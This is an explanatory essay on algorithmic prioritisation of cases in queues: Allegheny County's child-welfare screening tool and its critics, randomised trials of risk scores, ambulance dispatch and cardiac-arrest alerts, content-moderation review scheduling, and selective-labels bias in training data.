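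The tool uses linked county records on everyone in the report, including earlier reports, court and jail records, and birth records. It doesn't use race. For each child, it estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5% of the children in older data. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

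The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the county dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

The score can also set a default. Under the rules the county described in 2024, a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 triggers the "high-risk protocol". The screener then sees that label instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors make the final decision and can override either default. Investigators never see the score.

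Screeners decide on each report as it comes in rather than working down a ranked list, but capacity still limits how many reports they can send for investigation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that the county investigated about 45% of the reports it had a choice about, both before and after it introduced the tool. They think the rate stayed the same because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow. If so, when a high score gets one family investigated, another family probably goes without a visit.

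The high-risk default could use up much of this capacity. Three of the 20 steps should contain about 15% of children, but in the first two years the default covered about 26%, partly because one child's score applies to the whole household. If supervisors had never overridden it, these children would have made up more than half of those investigated.

### When the tool showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a fault made some database queries return zero when they should have found records. Screeners therefore saw scores that were too low or too high for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the displayed scores with recalculated scores for 11,802 reports.

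The tool changed staff decisions. After the launch, the share of families investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those whose recalculated score qualified them for the high-risk default. But staff didn't always follow the high-risk label. They investigated 66% of all families shown as high-risk, and 57% of those labeled that way only because of the fault.

Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they referred for investigation almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who didn't know the scores, then offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others they visited. Screeners' resistance to scores that were too high was less clear, except at the very top of the scale.

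De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners could correct the errors because they still had the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. However, some of the screeners' apparent skill may come from the way the scores were recalculated. A family's record can change after the call, for example when staff identify a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. If investigations led to some of these changes, the recalculated scores would partly reflect the screeners' own decisions. The researchers expected such changes to affect scores less than the fault did.

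This protection may weaken as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screeners, found that decisions by less experienced workers matched the scores more closely than decisions by senior workers who had screened calls before the tool arrived. Screeners who have never worked without a score may find it harder to notice a wrong one.

Staff may also pay attention to only part of the scale. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they seldom changed a decision to match a score. The caseworkers argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and had too little information about its present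 situation. The score may therefore have little effect on reports near the capacity line, where a small change in score would matter most in a strictly ranked queue.

### Race and the decision to investigate

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared Allegheny's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of following the tool automatically. They found that workers cut the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then supplied corrected data, which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The corrected shares are:

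| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Automatic, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Automatic, high-risk default only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The automatic policy that Cheng's team studied (third row) would have investigated many more children than the county did, so comparing it with workers is somewhat unfair. But a much stricter policy (last row) would still have produced a wider gap than the workers did. The tool alone had looked 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but looked 2 points less accurate once the data were corrected. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

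Workers kept the gap smaller than automation would have made it, but in these data it was almost the same as without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger improvement over a longer period. In 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, the county was initially 11 points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. They estimate that the tool reduced this gap by about 3 points and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

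Most of the change was among high-scoring families, for whom the county had set a default. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of these families increased for both races, slightly more for White children. The gap can therefore narrow because the county visits more White families, even if it visits just as many Black families with the same score as before.

Two of the three researchers in Rittenhouse's study helped develop the tool, and a before-and-after comparison can reflect other changes in the county. But for removals, the researchers also used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county investigates those whatever the score, and the results were similar.

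### The Colorado trial

None of these studies shows whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this in a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random half of households, the workers could also see each child's score, from 1 to 20. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

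Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which neither the tool nor the workers had. Children in the control group had 166 hospital admissions with an injury per 1,000 children. Access to the tool reduced this by about 34, or 21%. The evidence for injuries alone is fairly weak (p = 0.068), and an earlier version of their paper reported a 29% reduction. An index that combined injuries with five other hospital measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

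Surprisingly, the workers did not investigate more children overall or more of those with high scores. Their choices seem to have improved for other reasons. When workers had the tool, the children they decided not to investigate later had fewer signs of harm in their hospital records, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited.

The average harm across all children fell, which suggests that investigations themselves prevented some harm. If investigations did nothing, better selection would have made the investigated children look worse off and the others look healthier, but the average for all children would have stayed the same.

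Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a family's history, which left workers more time to consider what had changed. Notes from the meetings mention siblings, custody and the timing of events slightly more often when workers had the tool. A high score also doesn't mean another visit would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had had an investigation in the previous year. The workers may have been judging how much a visit would help, while the tool estimated only the risk.

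The trial is good evidence for giving staff a score, but not for requiring them to follow it. It also can't rule out harm to families in the control group. If a team has time for only so many investigations, investigating a family in the tool group could mean not investigating one in the control group. The researchers found no sign of this on days when more reports came with a score, but their estimates were imprecise.

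The racial results are even less certain. Among children with below-median scores in the control group, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to face an investigation, and this gap largely disappeared with the tool. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

A newer trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), randomised 4,752 children's referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Showing supervisors a score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later maltreatment reports fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, injuries fell without a clear fall in new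 reports. Fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries, because not all maltreatment is reported.

### Objections to the Allegheny tool

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited the Allegheny tool together. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* makes three main criticisms.

First, the tool gives a whole household one score. In the ACLU's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the five-year-old, but the oldest child's score puts the family under the high-risk protocol. In the audit, 33% of Black households received the high-risk label, compared with 20% of others. The county has a reason to look at siblings, since its staff had to assess every child in a report even before the tool existed. But it can do that without hiding the lower scores. The Colorado tool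 displayed each child's score and made the highest one most prominent.

The ACLU also objects to using data from jails, juvenile probation and behavioural health services, because some communities have much more contact with these systems than others. A poorer parent who gets treatment through a public programme leaves a county record, which a wealthy parent who pays privately for the same treatment may not. The audit's third criticism is that families can't change many of the facts that raise their score. HRDAG (2023) describes the effect as "permanent suspicion" with no means of recourse.

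Disability raises a similar concern. ACLU of Florida reports that households with a disabled resident could receive a higher risk label. Liu and colleagues mention reports that US Justice Department lawyers were considering whether the tool discriminated against disabled people. The tool's creators have argued that using such information may be justified if it makes predictions more accurate.

The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received no reply when they published. The county has defended the tool elsewhere. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), it agreed with its ethics reviewers that not using the most accurate measure available would raise serious ethical problems. In its 2024 research review, it argued that staff keep their discretion and that racial gaps have narrowed. It also said that before the tool, screeners investigated almost half of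 the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

That defence is strong against the claim that the tool made screening more racially unequal, but it doesn't address recourse, because a narrower average gap does not help a parent whose old jail record still raises the family's score. The county's risk figures also depend partly on the tool's own target, removal from home. The child-protection system helps to decide that outcome, and staff can observe it only after an investigation.

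The county still uses the tool despite these objections. Its undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as part of current screening. Rittenhouse and colleagues described it as current in July 2026 and named the third version, from 2019, as the latest.

### Ambulance categories and their targets

Emergency dispatchers also sort calls by urgency, but most of their decisions concern how soon help arrives rather than whether anyone investigates. In England, a call handler asks scripted questions, and the answers place the call in one of four categories. NHS England sets these standard response times:

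| Category | Example | Average response | 90% of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiac arrest | 7 minutes | within 15 minutes |
| 2 | Suspected stroke | 18 minutes | within 40 minutes |
| 3 | Burn that is not severe | no target | within 2 hours |
| 4 | Vomiting and diarrhoea | no target | within 3 hours |

A target for the average response time includes every minute of delay, so reaching a category 2 patient after two hours instead of one makes the figure worse. A 90% target measures only whether ambulances arrive by the deadline, so, like the Vancouver targets, it gives managers little reason to help category 3 patients who have already waited more than two hours.

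### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Software can listen to an emergency call and warn the dispatcher about a condition that would put the call in the top priority category. Blomberg and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021 as *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. The software is now dated, but the trial is still useful because it measured the model's accuracy separately from its effect on dispatchers.

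The model analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests, of which 654, or about one in eight, were confirmed. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of the flagged calls and no alert for the rest.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with an alert and 90.5% without one. The difference could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall in recognition to a 7-point rise. Yet the model on its own had detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts.

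These results are compatible because the model mostly caught arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway. In the group without alerts, dispatchers missed only 32 of the 336 arrests that the model detected. Even if every alert had worked, recognition among these calls would have risen by less than 10 percentage points. Alerts also couldn't help with the arrests that the model missed.

Dispatchers had another reason to discount the alerts, because seven out of eight were wrong. The alerts also seemed likely to save little time, since in an earlier test on recorded calls, Blomberg's group found that the model typically recognised a cardiac arrest after 44 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for dispatchers.

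The Copenhagen alert appeared when a trained dispatcher was already on the phone, so it could change only what the dispatcher noticed, whereas a radiology flag can move up a scan that nobody has opened. A model like Copenhagen's might do more for calls still waiting to be answered, but it would need some information from the caller before a dispatcher picked up.

### Software that answers the phone

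Some US dispatch centres now use software to screen calls to their non-emergency lines, which are often answered by the same staff who take 911 calls. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that more than a dozen centres were using a voice assistant from the start-up Aurelian, including those serving Snohomish County, Washington, and Chattanooga, Tennessee. The assistant takes down the details of matters such as noise complaints and parking violations, then files a report or passes the details to the police. If it detects an emergency, it transfers the caller to a person.

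Like the Mayo Clinic's seated care, this can reduce total waiting because it removes work from the dispatchers' queue. Suppose one dispatcher takes calls that last two minutes on average and is busy 60% of the time. Under the same assumptions as in the radiology model, callers wait an average of three minutes when calls are answered first come, first served. If software takes half of the calls, the dispatcher is busy 30% of the time and the average wait falls to about 51 seconds. The gain would be smaller if the centre already answered 911 calls first, because non-emergency callers would already have done most of the waiting.

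The number of centres using the software doesn't show how well it recognises emergencies on a line meant for minor problems. Suppose 10 of 1,000 callers to that line have a real emergency, and the software transfers 9 of them. Those 9 may reach a dispatcher sooner than if they had waited on hold. The tenth gets a routine report and, like someone who gets the wrong advice from ChatGPT Health, never enters the queue. The centre's records could show that call as successfully handled.

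## Review queues in content moderation

Large social media platforms use software to handle most posts that may break their rules, and send human reviewers the cases it can't classify with confidence. A post usually stays visible while it waits for review, so the harm from delay depends on how many people see it in the meantime.

### From a report to a decision

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook handled reports of content such as hate speech. When a user reported a video, the report created a job, and if a classifier flagged the same video, that created another. Software placed each job in a queue with others of the same language, region and suspected violation. When a reviewer with the right skills was free, the system chose a queue and gave them its highest-priority job. The reviewer could leave the video up, remove it or pass it to a colleague.

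Some reports never reach a reviewer. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), software may remove a post automatically when it rates a violation as nearly certain. Meta also says its technology can close a user's report without acting on the post. LinkedIn automatically settles about 10% of queued content, according to Social Media Today.

Facebook's reviewers once worked through reports in the order they arrived, and spent much of their time on minor or harmless posts. Meta now ranks posts by how severe they are, how quickly they are being shared, and how likely they are to break the rules.

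Small changes in staffing can matter as much as the ranking. In a simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, moving one queue to a different review site raised the time reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from joining the queue to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds.

### Counting views

The cμ rule needs to know how much harm each hour of delay does. For a post, that depends on its future audience, which nobody knows in advance. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure from Meta's practice called integrity value:

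(predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant gives some priority to a post with almost no expected audience, such as a threat aimed at one person.

Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, list three ranking rules that platforms use. One sorts by the probability of a violation, another multiplies that probability by recent views, and the third multiplies it by predicted future views. With these invented posts, each rule puts a different one first:

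| Post | Probability of violation | Probability × views in the last hour | Probability × future views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a small group | 90% | 90% × 100 = 90 | 90% × 200 = 180 |
| Yesterday's viral joke | 30% | 30% × 5,000 = 1,500 | 30% × 1,000 = 300 |
| New celebrity video | 20% | 20% × 500 = 100 | 20% × 50,000 = 10,000 |

The third rule can waste reviews on posts that were never going to spread, even though it seems the most sensible. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, one text post and one video arrive each hour, and staff can review one post an hour. An unreviewed text post does 2 points of harm an hour for five hours. An unreviewed video does 3 points in its first hour. After that, half of the videos do no more harm, and the other half do 6 points an hour for four hours.

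A new video has higher current harm than a new text post (3 points against 2) and a higher expected total (15 against 10), so both view-based rules always put it first. Every text post then does its full 10 points of harm. A better rule is to let each video run for an hour, review it only if it spreads, and use the other hours for text posts. Each video then does 3 points of harm and half of the text posts do their full 10, so the average is 8 points an hour instead of 10.

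Gocmen and colleagues turn this idea into a practical score by capping predicted future views:

probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted future views, up to a cap)

The score caps the priority of a post that might go viral, because staff can still review it later if it does. In simulations with real YouTube view histories but invented violation probabilities, the score cut views of violating posts by at least 3.6%, or could let staff prevent the same number of views with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. Two of the four researchers work at Meta.

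### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A platform that sorts posts into classes must also account for misclassified posts. In the model by Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, software first filters out the posts that look safest and assigns the rest to reviewers at random to keep workloads similar. Each reviewer has a separate queue and is busy almost all the time. A classifier labels the posts in each queue, and the reviewer takes the oldest post under whichever label has priority. A post's true class determines how long the review takes and how quickly delay causes harm, but the reviewer learns the class only by reviewing the post.

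Suppose 20 of 100 posts are harmful. The classifier labels 16 of these harmful, along with 8 of the 80 harmless posts. One third of the posts in the queue labelled harmful are therefore harmless, while the other queue contains 4 harmful posts and 72 harmless ones. Speeding up either queue means that some posts of both kinds are reviewed sooner.

The Pcμ rule gives each label, l, this index, and the reviewer serves the label with the highest:

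μₗ × Σₖ P(k | l) × cₖ(aₗ)

μₗ is the number of posts labeled l that a reviewer can finish in an hour, and aₗ is how long the oldest one has waited. P(k | l) is the share of posts labeled l that truly belong to class k, which can be calculated from the classifier's error rates and how common each class is. As before, cₖ(a) is how fast harm is growing after a wait of a.

Suppose that rate rises by 20 points for each hour a harmful post waits and by 1 for a harmless post, and that all reviews take equally long. A reviewer who trusted the labels would open a post labelled harmless first only if it had waited 20 times as long as the oldest post labelled harmful. But some labels are wrong, so the average hourly rise is (16 × 20 + 8) / 24 = 13.7 points for posts labelled harmful and (4 × 20 + 72) / 76 = 2 for posts labelled harmless. Under the Pcμ rule, which uses these averages, a post labelled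 harmless goes first once it has waited about 7 times as long, so the reviewer sooner reaches the 4 harmful posts mislabelled as harmless.

Lee and colleagues tested the Pcμ rule in simulations with real online comments, each mentioning one of five demographic groups. They divided each group's comments into toxic and non-toxic, making ten classes. The classifier was right 88% of the time on average but only 55% of the time in its worst class. The Pcμ rule's extra harm from delay, compared with a scheduler given every true class, was about 30% smaller than that of the rule that treats the classifier's labels as correct, and 60% to 70% smaller than that of the best of 672 versions of a reinforcement-learning scheduler. The researchers chose the arrival rates, review times and harm from delay themselves.

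A more accurate classifier doesn't always lower the cost of delay in a review queue. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are harmful. One classifier flags 10 of the harmful posts and no harmless ones, so it is 90% accurate. Another flags 18 harmful posts and 16 harmless ones, so it is 82% accurate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the lowest achievable cost of delay is about 35% less with the second classifier, because the first leaves half of the harmful posts in a queue with all 80 harmless ones, where the reviewer can't prioritize them. In the researchers' tests, queue costs differed by up to 15% to 20% among models with accuracies between 80% and 85%.

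The same model can help choose the number of reviewers and the first filter's settings together. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, 10,000 toxic and 40,000 other posts arrive in each period, and a reviewer can handle either 50 toxic posts or 200 others. Reviewing everything would take 400 reviewers, 200 for each type of post. If the filter kept 2% of the toxic posts and 40% of the others out of review, 316 reviewers would be enough, but 200 toxic posts would stay up unreviewed.

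Lee and colleagues add up the costs of filtering, wages, misclassification and delay, and choose the filter with the lowest total. A common alternative is to set a precision target, such as requiring 95% of filtered posts to be safe. In their experiments, total costs under this alternative varied greatly even between targets of 93% and 97%, because precision targets don't account for wages or delay.

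The Pcμ rule, like the generalised cμ rule, assumes that harm grows faster with time. This assumption stops being true once a post's audience has moved on, and Lee and colleagues defend it only for short periods.

### Posts that wait too long

Once a post has stopped spreading, a score based on future views moves it down the queue. This uses reviewers' time efficiently, but the person who reported the post may get an answer late or not at all.

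Some reports can also lose their place in the queue without anyone looking at them. In a 2024 decision, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation, examined a Polish post that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. Eleven users had reported it 12 times, but Meta's systems sent only two of the reports to human reviewers. Low priority was part of the problem, but both reviewers also left the post up.

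Makhijani and colleagues warn that a queue can go unreviewed if its reviewers also qualify for a higher-priority one. They simulated reserving 40% of reviewers' picks for a lower-priority group of queues. Strict ranking prevented more harm when there were few staff, but reserving picks prevented more when there were more staff. They also tested an ageing rule that scored each case by its probability of needing escalation plus a credit for time spent waiting. Increasing the credit reduced missed deadlines but lengthened waits for escalated cases.

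In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took tweets from one day in September 2022, had people label 540,000 of them, and checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Violent ones were no more likely to have disappeared than others, and those with more early engagement were, if anything, less likely. The researchers couldn't see whether a reviewer had looked at a tweet and kept it, so the 80% is not a measure of unreviewed posts. However, the findings on violence and engagement suggest that Twitter was not directing its effort towards the most severe or most visible hate.

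The classifiers in the study could not reliably separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, but they ranked tweets well. Of 100,000 tweets in a typical language, about 290 were hateful, and roughly half of those were among the 3,200 with the highest scores. A reviewer working through those 3,200 would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 if the tweets were reviewed in random order.

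When Tonneau and colleagues simulated ranked review with the number of moderators Twitter had reported, it prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German but negligible in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's global annual revenue. On these estimates, how far down the queue moderators could review depended more on the budget than on the technology.

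### Priority for certain users and reporters

Meta's cross-check programme gives extra review to posts by selected users, including celebrities, politicians and business partners. If Meta's first assessment finds that one of these posts breaks the rules, the post stays up until the extra review is finished. In a 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board reported that the extra review took more than five days on average and that the programme had operated with a backlog. The delay benefits the person who posted and leaves the post visible during the days when it spreads most.

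The Board recommended hiding severe violations during the extra review. It also wanted Meta to separate business partners from users whose speech matters for human rights, so that the two groups would not compete for the same reviewers.

Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms to give priority to notices of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", and to decide on them without undue delay. These are organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. In the earlier queue model, if their notices took up 1% of reviewers' time, strict priority would make other reports wait only about 1% longer. The arrangement therefore places little burden on other users as long as the notices are few and accurate, but it helps only with the kinds of harm that these organisations look for.

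### Replacing reviewers with AI

In 2025, Meta focused its proactive enforcement on illegal content and the most severe violations, which leaves milder violations more dependent on users' reports. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take on much of its review work over the next few years. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta would also rely less on outside companies, whose moderators had long done much of this work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models.

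By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) explains that the 90% in Hutchinson's headline refers to the review workload for particular types of content, not to Meta's staff.

Automating half of the cases shortens the human queue only if the company keeps enough reviewers. Suppose reviewers are busy 95% of the time, AI takes half of their cases and the company cuts half of the staff. The remaining reviewers are still busy 95% of the time. But if the AI takes the easy cases and the rest take 10% longer on average, the workload rises to about 105% of what the reviewers can handle, and the backlog grows without limit.

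Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta staff told the Guardian in November about "skeleton teams", some with half their former members. They said the moderation AI often removed posts it should have left up, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

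Both accounts could be true, because an average over all posts can improve while difficult cases get worse. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, used without examples, caught most hate only by flagging many harmless tweets. Meta's newer systems may well do better, but an overall error rate doesn't show how long a wrongly removed post stays down before someone restores it.

### Child-abuse reports that reach the police

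US platforms must report child sexual abuse material they find to the CyberTipline, a service of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. In a 2024 study, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that police had far more reports than they could investigate and struggled to choose among them. Two reports might each describe someone uploading a single image, but investigating them might reveal that only one of the uploaders was abusing a child.

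Many reports lacked the details that would help police tell them apart. Police may also need a warrant to open a file if the company doesn't indicate that someone there has viewed it. Replacing human reviewers with AI could therefore speed up a platform's queue but delay the police.

Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because platforms could now combine related reports. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million incidents, so police work probably fell by less than the number of reports did. In May 2024, a new US law, the REPORT Act, extended the time companies must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year. Police who take six months to reach a report are now more likely to find the evidence intact, but a child in danger will still have waited that long.

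## What is never learned about cases nobody reviewed

Staff usually find out whether a case was urgent only by reviewing it. For the 70 scans a day that the radiology department leaves unread, the hospital has a score but no finding. It can retrain and check its software using only the scans that radiologists read, and the software helped determine which scans those were.

Such data have selective labels, meaning they contain the true outcome only for cases that someone chose to review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses two probabilities to describe the problem. X is a case's recorded features, Y = 1 means the case is truly urgent, and D = 1 means someone reviewed it.

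- Rate among all cases with the same features: P(Y = 1 | X)
- Rate among reviewed cases with the same features: P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

A priority score needs the share of urgent cases among all those that look the same in the records, but a model trained on past reviews estimates that share only among the reviewed ones. The two shares are equal if staff are as likely to review the urgent cases as the others. Often staff aren't, because a nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating even if nobody writes it down.

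### Verification bias

Medical statisticians first studied this problem in research on diagnostic tests, where they call it verification bias. Suppose the department wants to measure its software's sensitivity over 100 days, during which it receives 10,000 scans, 1,000 of them urgent. The software flags 800 of the urgent scans, and radiologists read all of those. They also read about 31 of the 200 that it misses. Among the urgent scans they read, the software flagged 800 of 831, so its sensitivity appears to be 96%, although it is actually 80%. Its specificity appears to be 59% instead of 90%, because radiologists read every false alarm but few of the scans that the software correctly left unflagged.

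The correction Begg and Greenes published in 1983 takes the rate of disease among verified patients with each test result and applies it to everyone with that result. Radiologists read 1,300 unflagged scans and found 31 (2.4%) urgent. Applied to all 8,300 unflagged scans, that rate gives about 200 missed cases, which brings the estimated sensitivity back to 80%. But *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that these rates are unbiased only if the test result alone determines whom doctors verify. If radiologists also open unflagged scans when a ward doctor phones about a worrying patient, the scans they open will be urgent more often than the rest, and the correction will overstate the number missed.

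In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the issue for machine learning. One of their examples is bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether that person would fail to return. A biased study of a diagnostic test gives one wrong estimate, but a biased priority score can also change which cases staff review next, and so which outcomes are used to build the next score.

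### A score that creates its own evidence

Suppose a queue has 800 typical cases and 200 atypical ones, such as patients with unusual symptoms. Ten percent of each group is urgent. Staff review half of the typical cases but only 5% of the atypical ones, and every unreviewed case is recorded as not urgent.

| | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 |
| Truly urgent | 80 | 20 |
| Reviewed | 400 | 10 |
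| Urgent cases that staff find | 40 | 1 |
| Urgent share in the records | 5% | 0.5% |

A score retrained on these records rates typical cases as ten times as likely to be urgent as other cases, although the true risk is the same for both groups. Testing the score on the same records wouldn't reveal the mistake. Its predictions of 5% and 0.5% match the recorded rates exactly, and 40 of the 41 known urgent cases are in the group it ranks first. Its AUC is 0.59 on the records but 0.5 on the true outcomes.

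If staff now follow the score and spend all 410 reviews on typical cases, they will find about 41 urgent ones, as many as before. A manager who tracks the number of reviews and the share of reviewed cases that are urgent will see no change. But nobody will be reviewing atypical cases any more, so the records will show no urgent cases among them.

Leaving unreviewed cases out of the data would help in this example, because 10% of the reviewed cases in each group were urgent. But this works only because staff chose cases at random within each group. The estimate for atypical cases is also based on only ten cases, so one more or one fewer urgent case would change it from 10% to 20% or zero.

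Hospitals sometimes count untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024) note in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that some definitions of sepsis depend on a blood culture, so a patient who isn't given one is counted as not having sepsis. They cite the TREWS study by Adams and colleagues as an example.

### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019) looks for evidence about untested patients in what later happened to them. It covers 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9% of visits, using a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. The researchers trained a model mainly on the results of these tests, then applied it to all patients, tested and untested.

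The model rated many untested patients as high-risk, but its predictions for them were far too high. In the data reserved for checking the model, doctors had found 266 blockages. If the model's predictions had been accurate, there would have been another 2,738 among high-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested. Doctors had information that the model lacked, such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients.

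Doctors had still missed many people. Among untested patients in the highest of ten risk groups, 15.6% had a major heart problem or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk is above 2%. Some of these patients might have been too frail for treatment, but doctors who suspect a blockage order an ECG even for frail patients. Among high-risk patients without an ECG, 4.3% had such an event, so doctors seem not to have recognised the danger.

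The researchers also compared shifts, because some triage teams' patients were more likely to get a test. In the highest-risk fifth of patients, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third. Teams that prompt more tests may also give better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general should have helped lower-risk patients too, but those patients did no better on high-testing shifts. Their reply is good, though a more alert team might help the sickest patients most.

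### When the ranking reverses

The heart-attack model's predictions for untested patients were overconfident, but they still ranked those patients usefully. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how a model trained on selective labels can instead get the order backwards when its data can't reveal some forms of a disease.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 50 have a form of heart disease that doesn't appear on an ECG but causes alarming symptoms. Another 200 patients with abnormal ECGs have a form that does appear. Doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs, whatever their symptoms. They test 45 of the 50 patients with heart disease in the normal-ECG group and 45 of the other 950.

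| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get a test | 90 | 900 |
| Disease among tested patients | 50% | 25% |
| Disease among untested patients | 0.5% | 25% |

A model trained on tested patients, with the ECG as its only input, will assign twice as much risk to a normal ECG as to an abnormal one. This is correct for the patients in its training data, but among untested patients the model ranks the safest people first.

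Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in emergency department data. They trained three ECG models to predict which catheterised patients would get a stent or bypass surgery. The models' AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. Among untested patients, their AUCs for predicting a major heart problem or death within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

Later events are an imperfect measure of missed disease. Doctors may leave frail patients untested because they couldn't withstand treatment, and these patients may die of something else. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because the results also depended heavily on the condition a model was trained to predict. Models trained on three kinds of heart attack predicted the same events in the same untested patients with AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often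 leaves the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310.

A standard correction gives more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. In the researchers' simulation, weighting by each patient's true chance of getting a test prevented the reversal, but weighting by the ECG alone didn't. A hospital would rarely know that true chance, because it depended on symptoms missing from the model's data.

### Differences between reviewers

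If some reviewers open more cases than others, their extra reviews reveal outcomes that stricter colleagues would have missed. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these outcomes in a method called contraction. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 randomly assigned cases. Ana opens 60 and finds 9 urgent ones, while Ben opens 40 and finds 6. To compare the score's choices with Ben's, a manager removes the 20 lowest-scoring cases from Ana's 60. The manager doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because Ana opened all 60. If only one of the 20 removed cases was urgent, the remaining 40 include 8 urgent cases, compared with Ben's 6.

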